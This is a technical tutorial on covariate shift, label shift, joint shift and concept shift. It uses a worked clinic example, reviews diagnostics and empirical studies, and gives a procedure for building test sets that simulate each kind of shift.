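# Covariate shift, label shift and general distribution shift: definitions, and how test sets are made to simulate each

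## The three kinds of shift and what each holds fixed

Distribution shift, or dataset shift, is a difference between the data used to train a predictive model and the data the model is later used on. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) gives the examples of an email filter that fails on spam unlike the spam it was built on, and a company that develops recognition software for its own cameras and then wants to sell it for use on others. Ordinary testing does not catch such problems because testers usually set aside part of the original data for the test, so the score measures how well the model does on data like its training data.

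A model's transferability is how well it keeps its performance in an environment other than the one it was trained for. A tester can measure it by building a second test set that imitates the expected change, but that change is rarely specified precisely enough. In the example below, the same model is 80%, 64% and 56% accurate on three populations whose inputs look alike.

Researchers classify distribution shifts by which parts of the distribution change and which stay fixed. An example with a clinic and a single symptom is enough to explain the basic probability involved.

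### Joint, marginal and conditional distributions

The clinic records one input, X, for each patient, which is whether the patient coughs. The label, Y, is whether a thorough examination would find the patient ill or well. In the population that supplies the training data and the original test data, 10% of people are ill, and 80% of ill people and 20% of well people cough. The classifier labels everyone who coughs "ill" and everyone else "well".

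Multiplying out gives four groups:

- ill and coughing: 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08
- ill and not coughing: 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02
- well and coughing: 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18
- well and not coughing: 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72

The classifier is right about the ill who cough and the well who don't, so its accuracy is 0.08 + 0.72 = 80%. (A rule that labelled everybody well would score 90% here. It would also find no ill patients, which is why a clinic might still prefer the cough rule.)

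The four shares together are the joint distribution of X and Y, written P(X,Y). This is the source distribution, because the model is trained on data from this population. The target distribution, Q(X,Y), is the distribution of the data in deployment, or the one that a shifted test set simulates.

Adding up groups gives the marginal distributions, which describe one variable and ignore the other. P(X) shows that 0.08 + 0.18 = 26% of people cough. P(Y) shows that 10% are ill, and a class's share of all cases is called its prevalence. A conditional distribution describes one variable within a group defined by the other. P(X|Y), read "X given Y", gives the cough rates, which are 80% among the ill and 20% among the well. P(Y|X) gives the illness rates, which are 0.08 / 0.26 = 30.8% among those who cough and 0.02 / 0.74 = 2.7% among those who don't. Much of the confusion about shifts comes from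 mixing up these two conditionals.

Any joint distribution splits into a marginal and a conditional in two equivalent ways, as González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, set out before they define any shift:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X)

P(X,Y) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

The proportion of people who are ill and cough is 0.26 × 0.308 = 0.08 by the first line and 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08 by the second. The two lines are interchangeable as long as the distribution stays the same. When it changes, each line can be used to define a different kind of shift, in which its marginal changes and its conditional stays fixed.

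In covariate shift, the input distribution changes from P(X) to Q(X), while P(Y|X), the distribution of the label given the input, stays fixed. ("Covariate" is a statistical term for an input.) In label shift, the class proportions change from P(Y) to Q(Y), while P(X|Y), the distribution of inputs within each class, stays fixed. In a joint shift, often called general distribution shift, neither conditional stays fixed.

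### Three targets in which half the patients cough

Suppose that the share of patients who cough rises from 26% to 50%. There are many ways to get there.

An outbreak causes label shift if more people have the illness but its symptoms are the same and well people cough as often as before. The cough rates are still 80% among the ill and 20% among the well, so for half of all patients to cough, the new prevalence p must satisfy 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.5, which gives p = 0.5. Predicting illness from a cough is then correct for the ill who cough, who make up 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40 of all patients, and for the well who don't, who make up another 0.40. Accuracy is therefore 80%, the same as in the source.

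The shift can also come from a change in which patients visit the clinic. Suppose the clinic opens a service for people with coughs, and more of them come, whether or not they are ill, so that they now make up half of all patients. This is covariate shift, because the probability of illness is still 30.8% for patients who cough and 2.7% for those who don't. The prevalence is now 0.5 × 0.308 + 0.5 × 0.027 = 16.7%. The classifier is right about 30.8% of the patients who cough and 97.3% of the others, so its accuracy is 0.5 × 0.308 + 0.5 × 0.973 = 64%.

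The last population has a joint shift, because both conditionals change. A new strain of the illness causes coughing less often, and hay fever season makes well people cough more. Of all patients, 0.18 are ill and cough, 0.12 are ill and don't, 0.32 are well and cough, and 0.38 are well and don't. Half the patients cough, as before. The prevalence is 0.18 + 0.12 = 30%, and accuracy is 0.18 + 0.38 = 56%. Among those who cough, 0.18 / 0.50 = 36% are ill, up from 30.8%. Among the ill, 0.18 / 0.30 = 60% cough, down from 80%.

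| | Source | Label shift | Covariate shift | Joint shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, coughing | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.154 | 0.18 |
| Ill, not coughing | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.12 |
| Well, coughing | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.346 | 0.32 |
| Well, not coughing | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.486 | 0.38 |
| Share who cough | 26% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Share who are ill | 10% | 50% | 16.7% | 30% |
| Ill among those who cough | 30.8% | 80% | 30.8% | 36% |
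| Ill among those who don't | 2.7% | 20% | 2.7% | 24% |
| Coughing among the ill | 80% | 80% | 91.9% | 60% |
| Coughing among the well | 20% | 20% | 41.6% | 45.7% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 64% | 56% |

A clinic that tracks only the share of patients who cough sees the same rise, from 26% to 50%, in all three cases. Depending on the case, prevalence could be 50%, 16.7% or 30%, and the classifier could work as well as before or be barely more accurate than a coin flip.

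The four shares of patients (coughing or not, ill or not) add up to one, so three of them can be chosen freely. Covariate shift fixes two numbers, the illness rates among those who cough and those who don't, so the 50% who cough determines the rest. Label shift also fixes two numbers, the rates of coughing among the ill and the healthy, and the 50% again determines the rest. A joint shift fixes none, so when half the patients cough, accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

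The same calculation shows which results a tester can carry over from the original test. Under label shift, the classifier's accuracy within each class stays the same, and only the mix of classes changes. Under covariate shift, its accuracy on each kind of input stays the same, and only the mix of inputs changes. The classifier scores exactly 80% on the label-shift target only because, in this example, it is right equally often about the ill and the well. If it had been right about 80% of the ill and 95% of the well, the outbreak would have lowered its accuracy from 93.5% to 87.5%, even though the symptoms within each group stayed the same.

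### Concept shift: when the label changes its meaning

Sometimes the definition of "ill" changes while the patients stay the same. Suppose a health authority lowers the threshold for a diagnosis, so that half of the well people who cough now count as ill. The same people cough as before, so P(X) stays at 26%. The share of all patients who are ill and cough rises from 0.08 to 0.17, and the share who are well and cough falls from 0.18 to 0.09. Among those who cough, 65% are now ill, up from 30.8%, and among the ill, 89% cough, up from 80%. Both conditionals have changed, so this is a joint shift. It is the kind called concept shift, in which the same input can deserve a different label. The classifier's accuracy rises to 0.17 + 0.72 = 89%, so a shift need not reduce accuracy.

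Real labels do change in this way. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* lists diagnostic criteria for mental illness, job titles and the regional names for soft drinks in the United States. It also gives the extreme case, in which every cat is relabelled "dog" and every dog "cat" while the pictures stay the same. In the clinic, swapping "ill" and "well" for every patient would reduce accuracy from 80% to 20%, and someone who had only the unlabelled records could not detect the change.

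Usage of "concept shift" varies. González and colleagues also apply the term to a virus that mutates and produces different symptoms, though they leave this case out of their experiments. The symptoms change but the definition of the illness stays the same, so it is clearer to call this a joint shift and to keep "concept shift" for changes in what the label means.

González and colleagues left it out because they consider the problem essentially unlearnable when both marginals and both conditionals change. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) had similarly written in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* that shifts in which both factors change are rare in practice and impossible to solve. The clinic's joint-shift target is such a case, since all four distributions differ from the source. But this conclusion applies to adapting a model without new labels, whereas a tester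 who builds a shifted test set has the labels and can easily measure the 56%.

### A trap in the loose definitions

Many introductions name each shift after the thing that changes, which does not distinguish the three kinds. *Data-centric Artificial Intelligence* (Zha, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), a survey of work on engineering data, defines covariate shift as a shift in the input distribution, label shift as a shift in the label distribution, and general distribution shift as the case in which "both the input and label distributions are shifted".

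In all three targets, the share who cough rises from 26% to 50%, while the share who are ill rises from 10% to 50%, 16.7% or 30%, depending on the target. Both marginal distributions shift each time, so all three are general shifts by the survey's wording.

The same would usually happen with other numbers. Label shift normally changes the distribution of inputs too, because ill people and well people have different inputs. González and colleagues point out that, with two classes, it leaves that distribution unchanged only if the inputs are distributed identically in both classes, and then a classifier would have nothing to learn. Covariate shift usually changes the prevalence too, because illness is more common with some inputs than with others. But if coughs and fevers were equally good signs of illness, a clinic could see more coughs and correspondingly fewer fevers while the share of ill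 patients stayed the same. With one symptom that is either present or absent, as here, any covariate shift changes the prevalence.

Some real shifts also go undetected under the loose wording. A target could have 0.04 ill and coughing, 0.06 ill and not coughing, 0.22 well and coughing, and 0.68 well and not coughing. As in the source, 26% cough and 10% are ill, so neither the input distribution nor the label distribution has shifted. Yet only 40% of the ill now cough instead of 80%, and the classifier's accuracy has dropped from 80% to 72%. The health authority's new threshold would also count as a label shift under the loose wording, because it changed the prevalence but not the share of people who cough. Distinguishing the kinds of shift requires comparing the conditional distributions.

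Zha and colleagues recommend biased sampling for covariate and label shift, and typically learned methods for general shift. Nobody can check this recommendation while most label shifts also fit the description of a general shift.

Specialists also confuse which conditional is fixed. Moreno-Torres and colleagues correctly define label shift with P(X|Y) fixed in the body of their article, but in the closing summary they write the condition with P(Y|X) fixed. Read literally, that describes the clinic's covariate-shift target, where the prevalence changed because the mix of patients did. Under label shift, P(Y|X) changes because it depends on how common the illness is. A cough is four times as frequent among the ill as among the well (0.8 against 0.2). When one person is ill for every nine who are well, the ratio of ill to well among those who cough is 4 to 9, so 30.8% of them are ill. When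 the ill and the well are equal in number, the ratio is 4 to 1, so 80% are ill. A doctor should therefore draw a different conclusion from a cough in an outbreak, even though the illness and its symptoms are the same. The mistake is natural because the illness hasn't changed, and González and colleagues remark that a fixed P(Y|X) looks sensible at first glance.

### Where covariate shift and label shift coincide

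A shift can be both label shift and covariate shift in one situation. Suppose that every ill person coughs and no well person does. An outbreak raises the prevalence of illness from 10% to 50%, so the share of people who cough also rises from 10% to 50%. The cough rates are still 100% among the ill and 0% among the well, so this is label shift. The illness rates are still 100% among those who cough and 0% among those who don't, so it is also covariate shift.

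Every label shift is also a covariate shift when no input can belong to more than one class. González and colleagues illustrate this with two classes whose values fall in separate intervals on a line. Each value belongs to one class with certainty, and making a class more common doesn't change that. But a covariate shift isn't always a label shift, even when the classes don't overlap. Suppose ill people can have either a dry cough or a wet one, and dry coughs become more common among them. P(Y|X) stays the same, but this is not a label shift because the distribution of inputs within the ill class has changed.

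González and colleagues remove the ambiguity by counting a shift as covariate shift only if P(X|Y) changes. *Environment and Distribution Shift* accepts both names and advises that, when both apply, methods designed for label shift are often the better choice because they handle a short list of classes instead of high-dimensional inputs such as images. The overlap is harmless in testing, since a test set that satisfies both definitions is a fair test of either. It is also common, at least roughly, because people seldom disagree about labels such as whether a clear photograph shows a cat.

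Dive into Deep Learning gives an example that shows why overlap matters. A start-up wanted a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. It had samples from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it used blood from university students as the healthy comparison. The two groups were easy to tell apart because they differed in age, hormone levels, diet and much else that had little to do with the disease. The textbook calls this extreme covariate shift, which is correct if something in the blood is enough to determine the diagnosis. The healthy older men who would take the test in use are then inputs outside the source's support (the set of cases to which a distribution gives non-zero probability). If nothing in the blood determines the diagnosis, this is a joint shift instead. P(Y|X) has changed, because practically everyone with an older man's blood was ill in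 the start-up's data, while many such men are healthy among the people tested in use. The inputs within the healthy class have also changed.

The kind of shift can also depend on how finely the classes are divided. González and colleagues describe ecologists who count plankton in broad groups of species. A group often grows because one of its species has bloomed, which changes what the group's typical member looks like. This would be a label shift if the labels were species, but with groups as labels, P(X|Y) changes too. The same can happen in the clinic example. Suppose the 10% who are ill consist of 5% with strain A, all of whom cough, and 5% with strain B, of whom 60% cough. If strain A spreads to 45% of the population while strain B stays at 5%, the change is a label shift when the strain is recorded. When only "ill" and "well" are recorded, it is a joint shift, because the cough rate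 among the ill rises from 80% to 96% and the share of coughers who are ill rises from 30.8% to about 83%.

### Where the terms come from

These problems predate their names. In the 1970s the economist James Heckman worked on sample selection, where researchers know an outcome only for the people who entered the sample, and entry is linked to the outcome. Lenders face the same problem because they learn who repays only among the applicants they approved. Heckman modeled the selection too and added a term from that model to the main regression. This gives an unbiased result if both models are linear and their errors follow a joint normal distribution.

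Moreno-Torres and colleagues stress that selection is a cause of shift, not another kind of shift. Selection can produce covariate shift when it depends only on the inputs, label shift when it depends only on the class, and any kind of shift, alone or mixed, when it depends on both.

The term covariate shift goes back to Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). He studied sample surveys and designed experiments, where the observed inputs are distributed differently from those in the whole population. He showed that when a model is too simple to be exactly right, it is best in large samples to weight each observation by the ratio of the two input densities. In the closing discussion of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, Shimodaira recalls being asked at a Tokyo workshop why it was called covariate shift and answering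 that he had needed a title for the paper. An early definition on Kyoto University's *LSIC HOME PAGE*, which offers programs for his method, describes covariate shift only as a change in the distribution of the covariates in a regression and leaves the fixed P(Y|X) implicit.

*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) addresses the case where class proportions change but the distribution of inputs within each class stays fixed. In a case-control study, for example, researchers choose how many ill and healthy people to recruit, so a classifier trained on the data gives probabilities that are wrong for the general population. The paper's term for class proportions, "a priori probabilities", is reflected in the name "prior probability shift".

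Amos Storkey's opening chapter in the 2009 book presented the two side by side, with a separate account of how the data arise in each. His example of covariate shift is a smoking ban, which changes people's habits but not how a given habit affects the risk of lung cancer. He also disagreed with part of the earlier work, arguing that if a model has P(Y|X) right, a new mix of inputs is no reason to change any prediction. Weighting helps, he argued, only because it lets a model that is too simple to fit everywhere fit the region that matters. His argument concerns training. A new mix of inputs can still change a test result, as it did when the clinic's fell from 80% to 64% although no prediction rule or illness rate changed.

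Moreno-Torres and colleagues tried to settle the vocabulary three years later, after finding the same word in use for different things and different words for the same thing. One article they cite defines covariate shift as a change in P(Y|X), the reverse of the usual meaning. Another contains two definitions that do not agree with each other. Their own proposal ties the names to causes as well: covariate shift can occur only where the inputs cause the label, and label shift only where the label causes the inputs. The definitions by what stays fixed do without that condition and treat causal direction as a clue to which shift is likely. The main rival names are these:

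| Name | What stays fixed | Other names in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The label given the input | Population drift |
| Label shift | The inputs within each class | Prior probability shift, prior shift, target shift, class-prior change, class-distribution shift, global drift, distribution drift |
| Joint shift | Neither conditional | General distribution shift; sometimes dataset shift, which is also the name for all shifts together |
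| Concept shift | Neither conditional, though the inputs themselves may stay the same | Concept drift, functional relation change, class definition change |

Despite the proposal, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, recognise only two kinds of shift, covariate and "semantic" or "concept" shift, and don't treat label shift separately. By semantic shift they mainly mean new classes, such as a fox shown to a classifier trained on cats and dogs. But they formally define it as any change in P(Y|X), which would include the clinic's outbreak, even though the outbreak involved no new disease and didn't change the definition of the old one.

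## Finding out which shift a deployment brings

To simulate a deployment, a tester has to decide which of the two conditional distributions to hold fixed, if either. How well the tester can decide depends on what data is available from the deployment. Before there is any, the tester must rely on whatever is known about how the inputs and labels are generated.

### A first guess from cause and effect

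*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) assumes that the process by which a cause produces its effect doesn't depend on how common each cause is. When the inputs cause the label, this process is P(Y|X). A new mix of inputs then gives no reason to expect P(Y|X) to change, so covariate shift is the natural guess. The paper's example is predicting how cells splice genetic material from its sequence. Sequences differ between species, but the basic splicing mechanism is probably much the same.

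When the label causes the inputs, P(X|Y) is the stable process, so label shift is the natural guess. For example, a person's intention to write a 7 causes the image of a 7. If people start writing more 7s, they still form the digit as before. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) restates the rule that P(Y|X) should stay fixed only when X causes Y.

The rule concerns changes in the world, and it can fail when the change is in how cases get into the data. Illness causes coughs, so the rule predicts label shift at a clinic. This is correct during an outbreak, but not if the clinic has opened a service for people who cough. Schölkopf and colleagues also point to cases, described by Storkey, where both the distribution of the cause and the process linking it to the effect change. This can happen when researchers select cases by something that the cause and the effect both influence, or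 when two datasets differ in something that influences both the cause and the effect.

Their argument also assumes that no unmeasured variable affects both X and Y, which is often false for tables of personal or medical data. Many tables also mix the two causal directions. A patient's record may list smoking, which can cause the illness, and a cough, which the illness causes. The direction can also be unclear. An animal's species affects how its photograph looks, but the label comes from an annotator who looked at the photograph. This matters little for cats and dogs, where annotators agree and the two kinds of shift nearly coincide, but it matters more for a label such as "offensive", because a new group of annotators can change P(Y|X) without any change in the texts.

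### What unlabelled inputs can reveal

Companies often have plenty of inputs from a new environment before they have any labels. For a single numerical input, a two-sample test can show whether the distribution has changed. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, finds the largest gap between the two samples' cumulative distributions and computes how often chance would produce a gap that large.

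An image has thousands of inputs, so Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways of compressing the data before testing for shift. They used handwritten digits and small photographs, and altered the test sets by removing part of a class, adding noise, or making adversarial changes designed to fool a classifier. They varied the strength of the change and the share of images affected, and ran the detectors on samples of 10 to 10,000 images. Two-sample tests did best overall when run on the outputs of a classifier already trained for the task, which is convenient because the tester already has it. The theory behind this method assumes label shift, but the method also worked well on other shifts.

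Another detector is a domain classifier, a model trained to tell source inputs from target inputs. The tester trains it on half of each sample and measures its accuracy on the other halves. If the two held-out halves are the same size and accuracy is reliably above 50%, the inputs have changed. The classifier can also rank cases by how typical they are of the target. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the most typical ones and checking the original model on them. This gives an early warning of harm, but it doesn't estimate the average drop in performance, because these cases are the least like the source data.

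None of these tests identifies the kind of shift. In the clinic example, the best possible domain classifier would score 62% against each of the three targets, because the share of patients who cough is the same in all of them. Unlabelled inputs can sometimes exclude label shift, because under label shift the target's inputs must be a mixture of the source's classes in new proportions. If 80% of the ill and 20% of the well cough, label shift can't produce a population in which 90% cough. Covariate shift is harder to exclude, because P(Y|X) could stay the same under any change in the mix of inputs. Unlabelled inputs also can't reveal a change in the labels alone, such as the swapped diagnoses in the clinic example.

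### Splitting a drop in performance

With some labelled cases from the target, the tester can measure how far performance has dropped and look for the reason. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, split the drop into a part due to X and a part due to P(Y|X). Their method, DISDE, has to deal with the fact that P(Y|X) can be compared only at inputs that occur in both datasets. It therefore uses a shared distribution S, which gives the most weight to inputs that are common in both:

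s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Here p and q are the densities of the inputs in the source and the target. Suppose a model predicts whether people have a job. In the source, 80% of people are under 25, and in the target only 20% are. The model is wrong about 10% of the young and 30% of the older people in the source. In the target it is wrong about 10% of the young and 50% of the older people. The calculation then goes as follows:

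1. Measure the average error in each dataset. It is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14% in the source and 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 50% = 42% in the target.
2. Train a domain classifier that gives, for each input, the probability that it came from the target if both datasets were equally large. Here that is 20% for a young person and 80% for an older one.
3. Weight each source case by this probability, and each target case by one minus it. After weighting, both samples are half young and half older, which is the shared distribution.
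4. Average the errors again with these weights. The result is 20% for the source and 30% for the target.
5. Take the differences along the chain from 14% to 20% to 30% to 42%.

The middle step, 10 points, compares the same mix of people under the two versions of P(Y|X). The first and last steps, 6 and 12 points, come from changing the mix of people. So DISDE assigns 18 of the 28 points to changes in X and 10 to changes in P(Y|X).

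These shares depend on the choice of shared distribution. The last step uses the target's error rates, so it includes some of the extra difficulty with older people. If the tester instead applied the source's error rates to the target's mix of people, the error would be 26%. That would attribute 12 points to X and 16 to P(Y|X), so P(Y|X) would have the larger share instead of X. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that some of the allocation is arbitrary, though they found that other shared distributions rarely changed their qualitative conclusions.

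The part due to P(Y|X) also includes the effect of any label shift. To separate that effect from other changes, the tester can rerun the method with the class in place of the input, an option Cai and colleagues mention. The middle step then compares error rates within each class, which label shift doesn't change. Even if the middle step is zero, the conditional distribution may have changed, because better performance on some inputs can cancel worse performance on others.

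Cai and colleagues tried the method on shifts whose kind they knew. They trained a model to predict employment on census data from West Virginia, leaving out education, and applied it to Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. Accuracy fell from 70% in West Virginia to 61% in Maryland, and the method attributed much of the drop to a change in P(Y|X). When they added education and retrained the model, still only on West Virginia data, its accuracy in Maryland was 70%. The same difference between the states counts as a change in P(Y|X) when X leaves out education and as a change in the distribution of X when X includes it, so a tester has to say which columns make up X.

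They also built two age shifts. In one, the training data contained nobody over 25, and the drop fell mainly in the last step, which covers inputs that are rare or absent in the source. In the other, young people were over-represented, and more of the drop fell in the first step. The method correctly attributed both drops to X. A tester can check a constructed test set in the same way, by building the shift and seeing whether the decomposition recovers it.

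Finding out which shift affects an image model requires a compressed representation of the images, and the answer depends on which representation is used. Cai and colleagues examined a satellite-image model trained to produce similar features in the source and the target. Compared with ordinary training, less of the model's drop in performance came from a change in the features, but much more came from a change in the labels given the features, and the model did no better on the target.

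### Newer diagnostics

Average performance can also hide a large drop in one group. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduced SHIFT, which tests whether any sufficiently large subgroup has lost more than a tolerated amount of performance. The user sets the minimum subgroup size and the tolerated loss. SHIFT uses half the data to find the subgroup that seems worst affected and the other half to test it. It tests separately for changes in X and in P(Y|X). If a test is positive, a second round looks for a few variables that could explain the loss.

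In simulations with 8,000 cases from each distribution, SHIFT detected a change in P(Y|X) confined to a subgroup in 56% of trials, compared with 26% and 6% for two standard tests. It detected a change in X in 94% of trials, compared with 0% and 46% for the same two tests. SHIFT was the most sensitive of the three, but a negative result is weak evidence that nothing changed.

The most useful example for a tester is a model that predicts unplanned readmission to hospital. When Singh and colleagues moved it from an academic hospital to one that serves poorer patients, accuracy fell by 6.1 points on average, but by 15.4 points in a subgroup that made up 42% of the new hospital's patients. The number of emergency visits was the top variable for both kinds of change, but the two hospitals had extracted this number from their records differently. After the researchers corrected the extraction, the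 test for a harmful change in X was no longer significant. A test set that simulated this apparent shift would have reproduced a data error. The method works mainly on tables, and its second round considers only certain simple explanations.

Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, measures the change in P(Y|X) itself instead of its effect on one model's errors. The tester pools equal numbers of source and target cases and trains two domain classifiers, one that uses only X and one that uses X and Y. If P(Y|X) is the same in both datasets, then knowing the label doesn't help to tell where a case came from once the input is known. The score, called CJSD, is the amount by which the label improves the prediction:

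CJSD = (log loss using X) − (log loss using X and Y)

Log loss penalizes giving low probability to the right answer, and the tester measures it on cases not used for training. The true score is zero under covariate shift and at most ln 2, about 0.69. If both datasets have the same inputs and each input has only one label within each dataset, the score divided by ln 2 is the share of cases on which the datasets' labels disagree. A score of 0.07 then means they disagree on about 10% of cases.

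Oda compared ten measures on 202 pairs of datasets, most with built-in shifts of known kinds. Only CJSD and a nearest-neighbour estimate of the same quantity perfectly separated changes in P(Y|X) from changes in X. The nearest-neighbour version began to fail at 64 input dimensions, while CJSD still worked at 256 with a strong enough classifier.

Another of Oda's experiments is directly relevant to checking test sets made to simulate a shift. He built three generators of synthetic tables with the same inputs. One drew labels faithfully, one shuffled them between rows, and one flipped them in about a tenth of the input space. Checking each column separately revealed nothing wrong with the last two, but CJSD was 0.041 to 0.074 for the shuffled labels and 0.008 to 0.038 for the flipped ones, compared with at most 0.0002 for the faithful generator.

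CJSD doesn't separate label shift from joint shift, since both change P(Y|X). But the same reasoning works with the input and the label exchanged: the tester compares a domain classifier that uses only Y with one that uses both. Together the two scores distinguish all three kinds:

| Kind of shift | Does Y help once X is known? | Does X help once Y is known? |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | No | Yes |
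| Label shift | Yes | No |
| Joint shift | Yes | Yes |

If neither helps, there is either no shift or one that is both covariate and label shift.

CJSD also requires the datasets' inputs to overlap. If X alone almost always identifies which dataset a point came from, Y can add little, so a score near zero is inconclusive. A poor classifier can also create a false signal. In an example Oda constructed to show this, the score was 0.024 when the true value was zero, because the X-only classifier was too simple. More flexible classifiers removed the false signal.

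*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) addresses the case where source and target inputs don't overlap. The source contains no information about P(Y|X) at inputs it never produces, so comparing P(Y|X) at those inputs requires an extra assumption. The paper's DataShifts algorithm uses optimal transport, which pairs source inputs with target inputs so that the average distance within pairs is small. It bases the size of the change in X on this distance, and measures the change in labels as the average difference between the label distributions within pairs. The two sizes, multiplied by constants that depend on how sharply the model and its loss can change, give an upper limit on the rise in error. Chen and Xia applied the algorithm to an enzyme-prediction task and two image benchmarks, ColoredMNIST and PACS, and report that the results support the theory.

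DataShifts always gives a number, but that number doesn't identify covariate shift as defined here. The inputs it pairs usually differ a little, so their labels can differ too, even if P(Y|X) is the same in both datasets. If every source patient is 30, every target patient is 70, and the risk of illness rises with age in the same way in both datasets, DataShifts reports a change in labels as well as in inputs. CJSD is zero in this case, but it would also be zero if the risk at 70 had doubled between the source and target datasets. Because the two datasets have no ages in common, they can't show whether P(Y|X) changed.

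### What real tables show

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, used DISDE to find out which shifts occur in practice. Their benchmark, WhyShift, has five datasets from the US census and traffic records, with natural shifts between places and years. They first looked at datasets that earlier work had used as benchmarks, such as Adult and COMPAS, with the largest demographic group as the source and the smallest as the target. A model trained on the source did almost as well on the target as the best model trained on the target. So P(Y|X) had hardly changed in a way that affected prediction, and good results on these benchmarks were little evidence that a method could handle such changes.

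The new data looked different. Liu and colleagues examined 169 pairs of source and target in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. In 87.2% of them, more than half of the drop came from P(Y|X). (Their introduction gives the figure as 80%.) They chose seven pairs to illustrate the range:

| Prediction | Source and target | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to P(Y\|X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long taxi ride | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
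| High income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Moved house | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Severe accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| High income | Younger to older people | 11.2 | 0% |

The natural shifts contained too little covariate shift to study, so they made the last one themselves by sampling mostly people aged 25 or under for the source and mostly older people for the target. They used DISDE to confirm that this produced the intended shift.

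Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables cause most of the changes in P(Y|X). In the Puerto Rico case, they added census data on how well each person speaks English, and the drop shrank from 10.3 points to about 2. Adding the same variable made no significant difference when the target was South Dakota.

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) seemed to find a different cause. It tested 19 methods on 15 tasks from health, finance, education and politics. The gap between source and target accuracy correlated with the change in class proportions, at about 0.7, and wasn't clearly related to the paper's measures of change in X or in P(Y|X). The largest gap came in predicting whether pupils at new schools would answer the next question correctly. In that task, the share of correct answers fell from 69.5% to 43.7%, and the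 baseline model's accuracy fell by 34 percentage points.

Part of this correlation is simple arithmetic. In a task about lead in children's blood, nearly every method scored 97.1% on the source and 92.0% on the target. Those are the shares of children whose lead levels were not high, so a rule that labelled every child "not high" would get the same scores. We can tell from such a gap that the prevalence changed, but not why.

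The lack of a link with P(Y|X) is weak evidence too. To measure change in P(Y|X), Gardner and colleagues compared a trained network's internal activations on source and target inputs. This comparison uses no target labels, so it can't detect a change in the labels for given inputs. The measure correlated at 0.99 with their measure of change in X, although two hospital tasks with values in the tens of billions on both measures could have produced that figure by themselves. The researchers call all these measures approximate.

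So the two studies don't conflict about the kind of shift. Class proportions usually change whenever P(Y|X) does, and a pure label shift would count as a change in P(Y|X) in WhyShift and as a change in class proportions in TableShift. Neither study tested whether P(X|Y) stayed fixed, which separates label shift from joint shift. Liu and colleagues suspect missing variables, which would normally change both P(Y|X) and P(X|Y), so joint shift seems the better guess for many of their pairs. Neither study shows how common each kind of shift is in deployment, because both selected cases in which accuracy fell. The studies differ on whether models keep their ranking when the data shift.

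Later work has mostly extended the WhyShift approach. Singh and colleagues used a different model to study the same move from Nebraska to Louisiana and found harmful changes in both X and P(Y|X), which is consistent with the 62% in the table. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) used the WhyShift software to break down the performance drops of a model pretrained for tabular data. In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), Zeng, Liu and colleagues covered 7,650 pairs of US states and adapted models with 32 labelled cases from the target state. For public health insurance, this adaptation added an average of 1.2 points over all pairs and 5.4 points over the 500 worst pairs.

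All of this concerns tabular data, mainly from the census and hospitals. Liu and colleagues expect P(Y|X) to change less often for images and text, unless the labels are very noisy, because the input usually contains most of what an annotator needs.

### A procedure for the tester

1. Write down how cases enter each dataset, what causes what, and who assigns the labels. Check that every column and every class has the same definition in both places, and correct any differences in data extraction before simulating anything.
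2. Test the unlabelled target inputs for a change, using the model's outputs and a domain classifier. Look at the cases most typical of the target, and note how many of them have no close counterpart in the source.
3. Label a random sample from the target. Thirty-two cases may be enough to improve a model, but they are too few to measure a shift: an accuracy of 80% would have a margin of error of about 14 points. With 400 cases it is about 4 points.
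4. Compare the class proportions, then both conditionals, with the two pairs of domain classifiers in the CJSD table. Use DISDE to see how much each change matters to the model, and look for subgroups with much larger drops than the average.
5. Build the test set and repeat step 4 with it in place of the target sample. Don't let the same case appear on both sides, because a classifier can memorise it. Run the comparison on two random halves of the source as well, to see what score to expect when nothing has changed, and on a copy with a known share of labels flipped, to see whether the check would notice.
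6. Report which conditional the test set holds fixed and the evidence that the deployment does the same. For size, give the class proportions before and after, the domain classifier's accuracy on the inputs, and the change in each conditional with its margin of error. Also list the columns that count as X, the number of labelled target cases, and the share of target inputs for which the source has nothing comparable.

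## Making a label shift by sampling on the label

When the evidence points to label shift, the tester can build the test set from labelled source cases by choosing how many cases of each class to include and drawing that number at random from each class.

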